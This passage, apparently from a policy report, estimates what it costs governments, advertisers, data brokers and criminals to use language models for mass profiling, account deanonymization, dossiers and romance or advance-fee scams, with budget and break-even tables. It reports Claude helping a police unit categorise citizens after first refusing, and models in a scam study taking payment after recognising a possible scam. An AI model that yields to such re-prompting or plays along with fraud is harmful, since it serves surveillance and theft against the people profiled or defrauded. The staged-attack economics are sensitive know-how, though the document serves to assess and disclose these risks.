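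Demand from ordinary businesses should also keep lowering the price of the kind of work profiling requires. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, attracting investment in small, efficient models for specific jobs. For a model, sorting millions of customer emails is nearly the same job as sorting millions of strangers' posts. An attacker who can wait for discounted spare capacity is also less affected by a shortage than a company whose customers expect an answer in seconds.

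### Three rates for the forecast

In the slow case, prices fall by a factor of **3 a year**. This rate matches the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured and assumes that scarce chips cancel any gain from better hardware. It suits the text screen and other simple work that small models already do well. Even 3 may be too fast there, because Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.7 for the weakest models and list prices have been flat since 2024. Actors with their own hardware are more likely to see the full gain.

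In the middle case, prices fall **tenfold each year**. This is the top of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, and it agrees with the thousandfold fall in token prices between late 2021 and late 2024 that Chicago Booth reports. The rate suits estimates for matching anonymous accounts to names. It assumes that chip prices do not rise much further.

A fall of **30 times a year** is the fast case, for abilities that only the strongest models have, such as compiling full dossiers. This is close to the 31 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores. It is below Epoch AI's median of 50, which rests partly on short periods and leaves out reasoning models. No ability can get cheaper this quickly for long. Astra costs about 180 times as much per token as the cheapest model in the previous section's table, so at 30 times a year, a model of Astra's quality would be as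 cheap as that one in 18 months, and the slow rate would be the better guide from then on.

| Yearly fall | Best suited to | $1 of model use costs, a year later | Time for Astra's quality to reach today's cheapest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Text screens and trait profiles | 33 cents | 57 months |
| 10 times | Linking accounts to names | 10 cents | 27 months |
| 30 times | Full dossiers | 3 cents | 18 months |

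An attack's cost falls more slowly than the token prices in the table whenever it includes anything besides tokens. Suppose an attempt to identify an account's owner uses 7 cents of tokens and 20 web searches, which cost 10 to 28 cents in total. If token prices fall tenfold in a year and search fees stay the same, the cost of the attempt drops from 17–35 cents to 11–29 cents, a saving of 18% to 37%.

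## Which governments could afford it?

A government that spends only $100 million a year on security could pay for a model to screen the writing of 12 million adults, if it already held the text. The United States, Britain and China could each screen every adult, identify the owners of the most interesting accounts and compile full dossiers on thousands of people for less than 0.1% of the budgets below. None of them could easily pay for a full dossier on everyone, which would take more than a quarter of US intelligence spending.

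### What governments spend

The United States publishes two intelligence budget totals each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for the intelligence agencies' work as a whole, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists $73.3 billion for the national program and $27.8 billion for the military program in fiscal 2025, the latest year for which it has both amounts. Together they come to $101.1 billion, 59% more than in 2007, but inflation accounts for nearly all of the increase.

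The next totals will probably be larger. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*) and the same amount for 2027 (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026). For the military program, it requested $50.0 billion for 2027 (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*), 62% more than the $30.9 billion Congress approved for 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). Congress doesn't always follow requests, and in 2024 it gave the national program $4.1 billion more than the administration had requested. The breakdown of these totals is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for analyzing text.

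Britain funds its three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ, from the Single Intelligence Account. HM Treasury's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) shows that they spent £5.21 billion in the year to March 2025 (about $6.9 billion at $1.33 to the pound), up from £4.89 billion the year before. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets out a further real-terms rise of £600 million. In 2024-25 the agencies drew £323 million less cash than Parliament had approved, so a new program costing tens of millions of pounds would have fitted within that year's limits.

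China publishes no comparable intelligence budget. It reported spending about 1.4 trillion yuan a year on public security in the early 2020s, roughly $200 billion. That total covers ordinary police, courts and prisons as well as the state security service. Any figure for surveillance alone is an outside estimate. One percent of the Chinese total is therefore a much larger share of China's intelligence spending than one percent of the American total is of American intelligence spending.

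US immigration enforcement has a smaller budget and a narrower set of targets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) normally receives about $10 billion a year, and a 2025 law added about $75 billion over roughly four years. Its known surveillance contracts are small by comparison. Press reports in 2025 described $30 million for the data company Palantir to build a system called ImmigrationOS, $5.7 million for software that monitors social media, and up to $180 million for private contractors to find people's addresses. The largest contract pays mostly for human work, an expense that AI agents reduce.

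| Budget | Yearly amount | Basis | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, both programs, 2025 | $101.1 billion | Official | $101 million | $1.0 billion |
| UK Single Intelligence Account, 2024–25 | $6.9 billion | Official, converted | $7 million | $69 million |
| Chinese public security, early 2020s | About $200 billion | Official total, rounded and converted; surveillance share unknown | $200 million | $2 billion |
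| ICE, without the 2025 law's extra money | About $10 billion | Official, rounded | $10 million | $100 million |
| Hypothetical poorer state | $100 million | Assumed | $100,000 | $1 million |

### What earlier programs cost

Two well-known American programs suggest how much an agency will spend on a single surveillance system. The first collected phone records. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' call records. Under the narrower program that followed, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of a target and of people up to two steps away in the target's network of calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that the narrower program had cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019 and had given the FBI new information only twice.

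The other program, PRISM, collects e-mails, chats and files from American internet companies. A slide that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed its cost as $20 million a year. The government has confirmed that PRISM exists but has not published its cost, so the slide's figure is weaker evidence than the watchdog's.

Both programs started from chosen targets, so neither sum bought coverage of a whole population. The phone program averaged about $25 million a year, or 0.03% of US intelligence spending in 2018, and PRISM's reported cost was about the same share of 2013 spending. Access to networks cost more. The Washington Post reported from another leaked document that the NSA had budgeted $278 million in 2013, or 0.4% of that year's intelligence spending, to pay telecommunications companies for access to their cables and switches.

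By these precedents, a program that took 0.1% of the US budget would be large, and one that took 1% would be exceptional. With 0.03% of the budget, an agency today would have about $30 million a year. That would pay for twenty text screens of all US adults, or two to four rounds of the staged search described earlier, in which a cheap screen picks the targets for more expensive attacks.

Past surveillance programs mostly paid for collection. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) revisits the Snowden documents, which he helped report on for the *Guardian*. The NSA director at the time wanted to collect everything, but the agency could not analyze that much data in real time. When Congress asked for results, the agency could point to one case that depended on the program, an $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. Ball argues that pervasive surveillance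 now depends on policy and budget priorities rather than technology. The costs of reading text support his argument, but they don't show that analyzing more text would have caught more terrorists.

### What each budget would buy

The next table applies the earlier costs per person to each government. It assumes 55 million adults in Britain, 1.1 billion in China, 12 million in the hypothetical poorer state and, for ICE, the roughly 14 million people who live in the United States without authorization. As before, the staged search tries to name the people behind 1% of accounts and compiles $100 dossiers on 1% of those.

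| Government | Text screen | An attempt to name one account per adult, at $1 to $4 | Full dossier on each adult | Staged search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | $1.5 million | $270 million to $1.1 billion | $27 billion | $7 million to $15 million |
| UK agencies | $0.3 million | $55 million to $220 million | $5.5 billion | $1.4 million to $3 million |
| China | $6 million | $1.1 billion to $4.4 billion | $110 billion | $28 million to $61 million |
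| ICE | $76,000 | $14 million to $56 million | $1.4 billion | $0.4 million to $0.8 million |
| Poorer state | $65,000 | $12 million to $48 million | $1.2 billion | $0.3 million to $0.7 million |

All five could buy the text screen with 0.1% of their budgets. Even the poorer state would have a third of its $100,000 left, though that would not be enough to hire an engineer.

Budgets matter most for the attack that names accounts. At $1 to $4 per attempt, a pass over everybody would take 0.3% to 1.1% of the US budget, 0.6% to 2.2% of the Chinese one and 0.8% to 3.2% of the British one. Newer models lower those shares. At 17 to 35 cents per attempt, the earlier estimate for GPT-6.1 Terra with 20 searches, the American pass would cost $46 million to $95 million, within 0.1% of the budget. Britain would pay $9 million to $19 million, more than 0.1% of its budget but well under 1%. The poorer state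 would still need 2% to 4% of its budget. Most attempts would also produce no name, so few agencies would pay for a pass over everybody when a screen can pick the accounts worth the money.

None of the five could afford full dossiers on everyone with 1% of its budget. They would cost ICE 14% of its ordinary budget, the British agencies 80% of theirs and the poorer state twelve times everything it spends. ICE could afford short dossiers of 70 to 100 facts. At under $3 per dossier, covering 14 million people would cost less than $42 million, or 0.4% of its ordinary budget.

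The staged search would cost no more than 0.1% of the budget for every government except the poorer state, where it would cost 0.3% to 0.7%. It would produce about 27,000 dossiers in the United States, 5,500 in Britain and 110,000 in China. Reading the American dossiers at 50 minutes each would occupy about eleven analysts for a year. This makes the staged search the easiest attack for governments to both pay for and use.

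The estimates use public list prices and leave out the cost of data. Unlike most other attackers, a government may own the computers and often already has the data.

### Data that agencies already hold

Intelligence agencies buy much of what an attacker needs. In a 2022 report, declassified in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence examined data that anyone can buy, which they called commercially available information. They found that it now covers nearly everyone and includes details that an agency could once have learned only by investigating a particular person. One example was a Defense Intelligence Agency arrangement to obtain smartphone location data. The advisers warned that such data could identify everyone who attended a protest, and that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they held.

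These purchases can replace the hardest part of deanonymization. Ball writes that a person who once connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or logs in to a delivery service with an X account, creates a record that ties the pseudonym to a name and perhaps a home address. He writes that federal agencies can legally buy bulk data of this kind. An agency with such a record can look up the name at almost no cost, and needs an AI agent only for accounts that have no such record. Ball's scenario is an imagined crackdown on protesters, and he doesn't estimate how many accounts the records would cover.

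A government also has records that nobody sells, such as visa applications, tax returns and police files. Banks, for example, send the US Treasury four million suspicious-activity reports each year. If an average report takes 2,000 tokens, a small model at the text screen's prices could read all of them and write a 200-token summary of each for about $1,100 a year. GPT-6 Astra could do the same for $120,000. Human readers paid the private investigators' $72 an hour would cost $48 million at ten minutes a report.

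Someone would still have to act on the results. If the model flagged 1% of the reports, staff would have 40,000 to check. At ten minutes each, that is about a year's work for three or four full-time people. An office that has always lacked the staff to read its archive could start using all of it without a new budget line.

The same calculation applies to people a government already has a reason to check. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, mentions a reported American program from early 2025 that used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. If the program covered 1.5 million people at 50,000 tokens each, screening them all once would cost about $8,000 at late 2026 prices. Visa forms can also ask applicants for their account names, so the government doesn't have to search for them.

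### Computing and access to models

Agencies have bought large amounts of commercial computing for more than a decade. The CIA signed a contract with Amazon worth about $600 million in 2013. In 2020 it chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for a successor contract reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Privacy International cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Britain had contracted with Amazon to host its intelligence agencies' data, and says the United States has set aside significant funding for AI chips and data-center space. These deals cover all kinds of work, and none of the published totals shows how much of the computing goes to language models.

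A text screen needs so little computing power that the gap in the record hardly matters. One rack of Blackwell chips would need about 50 days to screen all US adults and ten to screen Britain's. The NSA's data center in Utah, which cost about $1.5 billion to build, was reportedly designed for 65 megawatts of power. A tenth of that would run about 46 such racks, which could screen all US adults in roughly a day. The site predates modern AI chips, so this comparison illustrates scale and doesn't describe what runs there.

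Secure computing costs more than the public kind because providers have to build and staff it separately. If it cost ten times as much, the American screen would cost $15 million instead of $1.5 million, still less than 0.02% of the intelligence budget. A full pass of naming attempts is harder to run on an isolated system because the agent has to search the open web.

Western agencies also have access to the strongest commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Antipov reported in September 2026 that the NSA was still testing Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in American military networks and to study foreign infrastructure, even after Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought in court over the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance. Those are hacking tasks, so they are little evidence of whether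 agencies use the models for profiling. According to Privacy International, the heads of the CIA and MI6 described uses closer to profiling in 2024, including summarizing material and finding key information in large collections.

Britain's government has also put an extra £330 million over four years into its National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs start-ups whose technology has both civilian and security uses. That is £82.5 million a year, less than 2% of what the agencies spend, and it goes to companies rather than operations. But it would pay for Britain's staged search many times over.

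Privacy International concluded that agencies appear to use AI to analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The agencies disclose almost nothing, so its researchers inferred this from leaked documents, guarded procurement notices and public speeches. The findings are reasonable evidence that agencies use such tools, but poor evidence of how many people the tools cover.

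### What states have been caught doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, provides the most detailed public evidence. It describes surveillance operations that the company found on its Claude models between January and July. Most of the operations involved people whom Anthropic linked to the governments of China, Iran or Mali.

China's cases look like routine office work. One operator produced files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file followed an internal template with a heading for leverage officials could use against the person. Anthropic says this kind of unit once consisted of many teams of analysts, and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. Producing 3,000 a month would cost under $9,000 if each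 resembled a short dossier, and $300,000 if each resembled the $100 kind.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau went further and wrote a manual so that colleagues could repeat its method. In another case linked to the police, Claude refused at first, but after further prompting helped sort ten private citizens into categories for official "control", which can include coercive questioning.

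The Iranian cases show that a useful screen can require little data. One unit gave Claude 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At the length of the tweets in Du and colleagues' study, that is about 4.3 million tokens. Processing them with a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens would cost about 43 cents. The same organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. At $100 each, full dossiers on all of them would cost about $640,000.

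Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making state spying cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits most of the cases, in which the operators went after dissidents, diaspora groups and religious minorities that their governments had pursued for years. Deibert, who founded the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates digital spying on civil society, warned a Canadian parliamentary committee of a surge in the pursuit of critics abroad (*The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* argues that AI lets states monitor and profile people across borders faster and often more cheaply.

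That pattern could also reflect where the evidence was gathered. Anthropic can see only operations that used Claude, and an agency screening its whole population would have good reason to do it on its own computers. Klein said that some actors moved to open models once Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. None of the surveillance cases needed Anthropic's strongest models, so those actors probably lost little by moving. Tech Policy Press adds that the people affected often face serious risks if they report what happened, which leaves the record incomplete.

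### Poorer states and their suppliers

A state without engineers can buy a finished system. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The account's owner was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the region. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and returned each writer's likely location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each. The platform then wrote briefings in the style of an Arabic government report. Anthropic found the platform at the pilot stage and saw no sign that anyone had used it against real targets.

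Vendors seldom publish prices, but poorer governments have paid far more for far narrower tools. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, charged a $500,000 setup fee plus $650,000 to break into ten iPhones. That $1.15 million would cover the model costs of screening about 210 million people. If a vendor charged ten times its model costs, screening the hypothetical state's 12 million adults would cost $650,000, less than 1% of that state's budget. At the same markup, the staged search would cost $3 million to $7 million, too much for a routine program but possible for a government that feels threatened.

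Mali's government took a cheaper route. One person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and write Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and takes in call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognize speakers who change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry. A language model will write an intelligence dossier for any phone number. The developer had the warrant check removed from the dossier step, and the system keeps the data indefinitely.

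Lakana 360 is the only case in the threat report that covers a whole country, and it contradicts the idea that population-scale systems will appear first in rich states. One consultant did work that would normally take a team. At the $300,000 per engineer assumed earlier, replacing ten engineers with one saves $2.7 million a year, many times what the model's reading costs. The service also doesn't need the middle depth of attack, because it can use the registry to match phone users to names without an agent.

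The platform runs on local models inside Mali, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's use of Claude but not the system. It could easily read every text message. If each SIM card carried 200 tokens of messages a day, a year's traffic would be 1.8 trillion tokens, and processing it would cost about $180,000 at $0.10 per million tokens or take one rack of Blackwell chips about a week. But transcribing five minutes of calls a day for each SIM card would cost about $230 million a year at Google's price, and models probably handle Bambara, the country's most widely spoken language, much less well than French. Unless its own speech model is very cheap to run, the service would have to choose whose calls to transcribe.

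## Which companies and criminals could afford it?

Meta earns about $70 a year from each person who uses its apps daily, roughly 13,000 times what it costs to screen that person's text. The largest advertising companies could easily pay for a model to read their users' writing, though they might learn little new from it. Data brokers earn much less per person and can afford to run only the cheapest attacks on everyone. A criminal who spends $3 on a dossier for each target can profit if about one target in 700 loses a typical amount. A stalker with a single target needs only a few dollars.

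### The gain-per-person test

A government pays for surveillance from a budget and expects no income from it. An actor seeking profit can pay for each attack out of the proceeds of earlier ones, so a small budget is less of an obstacle. What matters is whether the expected gain per person exceeds the unit cost:

Profit = N × (p × G − U) − F

N is the number of people attacked, p is the chance that an attack on one person pays off, G is the gain when it does, U is the unit cost and F is the fixed cost of setting up. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks.

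If p × G is larger than U, each additional target adds to the profit. Suppose an attack costs 1 cent per person and brings in 2 cents on average. Ignoring fixed costs, a criminal who starts with $1,000 and reinvests everything doubles the money each round and reaches a total of 270 million people during the twelfth. If the same attack brought in only half a cent per person, even a billionaire would lose more money with each person added.

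### What advertising companies earn and spend

Meta took in $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, when an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months was $181.7 billion, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Adding the $73 billion to $76 billion that Meta forecast for the fourth quarter gives about $255 billion for the year, or $70 per daily user. Revenue per user is much higher in the United States and Canada, where it was above $200 per Facebook user in 2023, the last year for which Meta gave regional figures.

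Google's advertising revenue for the same quarter was $82.0 billion, up 11% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Google doesn't publish its total number of users. If it has 4 billion, that rate comes to about $80 a year in advertising revenue per user.

Both companies spend far more on computing than any of these attacks would cost. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter and would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It has also committed to $924.4 billion of purchases in the coming years (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

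| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $63.1 billion | $82.0 billion |
| Users | 3.64 billion a day | 4 billion (assumed) |
| Yearly revenue per user | About $70 | About $80 |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | $51.4 billion (all of Alphabet) |
| Capital spending expected for 2026 | $135 billion to $145 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion (all of Alphabet) |
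| One text screen of every user, at list price | $20 million | $22 million |

A text screen of all Meta's users would cost about as much as Meta spends on equipment in 75 minutes. Most of that equipment serves other purposes, such as training models and choosing which posts to show, and a large part of Google's serves cloud customers. But a screen of 4 billion people would use about as many tokens as Google processes in two days, and neither Meta nor Google would have to buy anything to run such a screen.

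### Ad systems already infer traits

Platforms were inferring traits long before language models could, with much cheaper statistical methods. The best-known early demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and filled in questionnaires. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, then used simple regressions to predict each trait from them.

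The model could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time, a gay man from a heterosexual one 88% of the time, and a Black volunteer from a white one 95% of the time. This is a favorable test, because the model sees one person of each kind and only has to tell them apart. Accuracy over a whole population would be lower for rare traits, for the same reason that precision falls when few accounts have a match. The predictions did not depend on obvious clues, since fewer than 5% of the gay volunteers had liked anything explicitly gay. Much of the signal came from ordinary tastes in music, television and food.

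A modern ad system goes a step further and leaves the traits unnamed. For each ad slot, it predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate ad or buy the product, based on what the user has clicked, watched and bought before. It then weighs that prediction against what each advertiser will pay. The system doesn't need a column marked "has a bad knee" if it has learned that people who behave like tidewrack buy knee braces. The Australian study of Facebook ads showed that the trait can still be recovered.

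Such a prediction costs a tiny fraction of a cent, and platforms make billions of them a day. Inferring the attributes of whole populations for advertising has been affordable and routine for more than a decade.

### What reading text would add

A language model would help most with people whose behavior reveals little. Someone who has just joined a site has no click history, but a few posts are enough for a rough profile. People also write about plans before they act on them. If tidewrack tells a chatbot that her lease ends in March and she can no longer manage stairs, a seller of ground-floor apartments could reach her before she searches for one.

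Updating a profile every month costs about 0.7 cents per person per year at the earlier prices, or about $24 million a year for all of Meta's users. A 0.01% rise in Meta's revenue would cover that.

It is harder to say whether text would produce even that much, because clicks and purchases predict what someone will buy better than their opinions do. Neither Meta nor Google reports how much of its ad revenue depends on reading what people write. Both have probably tested this, since trying it costs little, and probably use it wherever it helps.

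Conversations with chatbots are the most valuable text for companies to add to their data on people, since people tell chatbots things they would not post. In October 2025 Meta announced that, starting that December, it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. It left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. Meta also said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. To keep that promise, its software has to recognize those subjects in a conversation, and software that can do that needs little more to infer the person's own traits.

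OpenAI took a narrower position in January 2026, when it announced a test of ads in ChatGPT. It said it would match ads to the subject of the conversation, keep conversations from advertisers and show no ads beside sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Advertisers learn little about individuals under either company's policy. The company that runs the chatbot makes the inferences, and advertisers buy ads targeted with them.

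Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If each wrote 500 tokens a day, a small model could process a year of their messages for $18 million. Profiling them would cost even less, because the chatbot already processes each message to answer it and would only have to generate a few more words to record a trait. Privacy law and company policy, rather than cost, therefore now limit what these companies can infer.

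### Data brokers

Data brokers' customers include marketers, lenders and landlords. In *Data Brokers* (2014), the US Federal Trade Commission examined nine brokers and found that they had earned a combined $426 million in 2012, or $47 million each on average. One of them had 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer. A broker with average earnings and records on all 240 million US adults at the time would have earned about 20 cents per adult that year.

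Single records sell for much less than that, unless they are sensitive. The *Financial Times* reported in 2013 that a person's age, sex and location cost a twentieth of a cent. A name and address from a list of people with an illness such as cancer or depression cost 26 cents. Those prices are old, and brokers negotiate. More recently, in 2023, Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought records on American military personnel, including names, home addresses and health conditions, for as little as 12 cents each.

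Screening one person's text costs about half a cent, and a broker profits if selling the inferred trait brings in more than that per person screened. That income is the price of a record, times the share of people who have the trait, times the number of buyers. Ordinary traits bring in too little. A record of someone's age and sex sells for a twentieth of a cent, so a broker would have to sell it eleven times to cover one screen, and the broker probably has both facts from other sources. A record of someone's illness sells for 26 cents, so one buyer covers the cost of screening if the screen finds the illness in one person in 48.

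That calculation assumes the broker already has 50,000 tokens of each person's writing, but most brokers hold purchase histories and public records instead. If the text cost 10 cents per person, the broker would have to find an illness in 41% of people to break even if it sold each finding once. Brokers are therefore most likely to use language models on records they already own or on text they can collect for almost nothing, such as public posts and reviews.

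Deeper attacks aren't profitable to run on everyone. Trying to name the owner of an anonymous account costs 17 to 35 cents, about as much as a broker earned from a person in a year. But a broker can wait to compile a dossier until a customer orders one. American landlords commonly pay $25 to $50 for a report on a prospective tenant, enough to cover a short dossier at under $3 or a more thorough one at $16. Brokers can therefore offer a dossier on any adult at a profit without spending $27 billion to compile them all in advance.

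### Criminals who tailor their attacks

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between sending the same message or malicious software to millions of people and spending weeks studying one valuable target, such as a bank. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, suits the first approach because everyone wants their files back. Ordinary people were safe from the second because studying them cost more than they could be made to pay. A model that reads a victim's files can find what that person would pay to keep private, cheaply enough to profit from a victim of modest means.

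To test this, Carlini and colleagues used half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. An attacker would normally have to steal such data, but what the model does with it afterward is an inference attack. The researchers first compared language models with older software that searches for passwords and card numbers. The older software cost $1.50 for the whole collection and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600 with precision above 95%, but the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. The extra expense would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than 40 cents to the attacker.

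In the second test, the researchers gave a model all of each employee's e-mails, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people the employee was writing to. It inferred from remarks about groceries and meeting for breakfast that one man was married and having an affair with a colleague. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time, did this reliably, and processing the whole collection with it would have cost several thousand dollars.

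That price has probably fallen sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read, 30 times the price of the cheapest models in late 2026. If one of those can do the same job, the bill falls from $3,000 to $100, or 67 cents per mailbox. Carlini and colleagues predicted such a fall and concluded that the attacks that weren't yet profitable would become so.

Searching random images is still a poor investment. In another test, a model searched a million images from the web for sensitive financial documents. It flagged 210, of which only 12 were real. At 1 cent per image, that is more than $800 per document found. Today's cheapest models could read the same million images for $26 to $129, or about $2 to $11 per document, if they are good enough. An attacker who starts with one person's photographs finds far more per image. From 540 pictures on one researcher's phone, a model recovered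 relatives' birth dates and addresses, and a piece of medical information from a scanned invoice.

When the researchers translated their test documents into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the older software found only 21 passwords, while the language model's results varied by about 6% across languages. People whose language had protected them from automated searches would lose that protection. Criminals can also tolerate errors. If 10% of attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker's income falls by 10%, with no other consequence.

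### Scams run by AI agents

A romance scam, in which the scammer pretends to fall in love with the victim and then asks for money, used to need a person to write the messages. Criminal groups have met this need partly through forced labor. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. In one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, using software built on American AI models. Assuming it cost $500 a month to keep him there, his bosses spent about 1 cent per target, the same order of magnitude as a text screen.

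Most of the remaining work could be automated. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that 87% of the labor in romance-baiting operations is systematic conversation that a model can take over. In a week-long experiment, participants talked to either a human operator or an AI agent. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human. The participants weren't risking their savings, so the gap may be smaller in a real scam.

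Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, measured what such an agent costs. They had 19 models each attempt a complete romance scam ten times on an imitation internet with a dating site, a social network and webmail. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent an e-mail asking for a bank transfer. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), all 21 successes came from open-weight models. Closed models generally stopped earlier, and some smaller models couldn't complete the sequence. A run cost about 30 cents on average. The researchers conclude that medium-sized open models can cut a scammer's costs by more than 90% compared with human labor.

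The simulated victims were programmed to comply, so the experiment measures cost and ability but not how many people would pay. It also omits account bans and targets who argue or lose interest. The lower cost still matters because it changes which people are worth contacting. If a conversation costs $3 when a human runs it and 30 cents when an agent does, using the agent can be profitable in a group where victims are ten times rarer.

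The finding that closed models refused may not hold for less obvious scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". Eight models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, played the part in almost every conversation. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. In 133 of those, the seller took the money after recognizing that it might be taking part in a scam.

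The buyers were models too, so the payment rate would be much lower than 61% with real people. But at 1.5 cents per conversation and a minimum payment of $35, the scam covers its model costs even if only one buyer in 2,300 pays.

Squire's results also show why a scammer would want to profile people first. Squire gave the buyers four personalities. Three of them, including one that said it disliked paying in advance, paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller model agreed to play its role. The fourth wanted proof of who the seller was, and paid in 21%. A scammer who could tell from someone's posts which kind of buyer they were could skip most of the people who wouldn't pay.

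### A break-even example

An attack pays for itself when its success rate exceeds its unit cost divided by the gain per victim. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission data on romance scams for the first three quarters of 2025, when 33,914 people reported losing money, with a median loss of about $2,050. Losses totalled $1.162 billion, and a few very large ones raised the average to about $34,000. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) gives an average of just over A$8,500 for Australia. The table compares the US median, the more cautious choice, with the $35 from the furniture scam.

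| Attack | Unit cost | Break-even success rate, $2,050 per victim | Break-even success rate, $35 per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text screen | 0.54 cents | 1 in 380,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Conversation with an AI agent | 30 cents | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 120 |
| Attempt to name an account's owner | 35 cents | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Short dossier | $3 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 12 |
| Dossier that answers 55% of intrusive questions | $16 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 2 |
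| Full dossier | $100 | 1 in 20 | Never |

Scammers have to spend some of what a victim sends on accounts and on people to move the money. If they keep half, each success rate in the table has to double.

An attacker can also combine the stages, as a government does in a staged search. Suppose a scammer has posts from 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000 would eventually send $2,050. Each conversation with the scammer's AI agent costs 30 cents.

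- **Contact everyone.** The conversations cost $30,000 and the ten victims pay $20,500, so the scammer loses $9,500.
- **Screen first.** A text screen of all 100,000 costs $540. The agent contacts only the 10,000 people whom the model rates most likely to pay, for $3,000. If the screen catches six of the ten victims, they pay $12,300 and the scammer makes $8,760.
- **Add dossiers for everyone contacted.** Short dossiers on all 10,000 cost $30,000. They would have to bring in 15 more victims to be worth it.
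- **Add dossiers only for people who reply.** If 300 people keep talking, their dossiers cost $900. One additional victim in every two such campaigns would cover that.

Conversations that end early cost less than 30 cents, so contacting everyone would lose less money than the example suggests. The success rates are assumptions, and nobody outside the criminal groups knows the true ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. The cheap screen can make a losing scam profitable, and the more expensive attack is worth paying for only after a person has responded.

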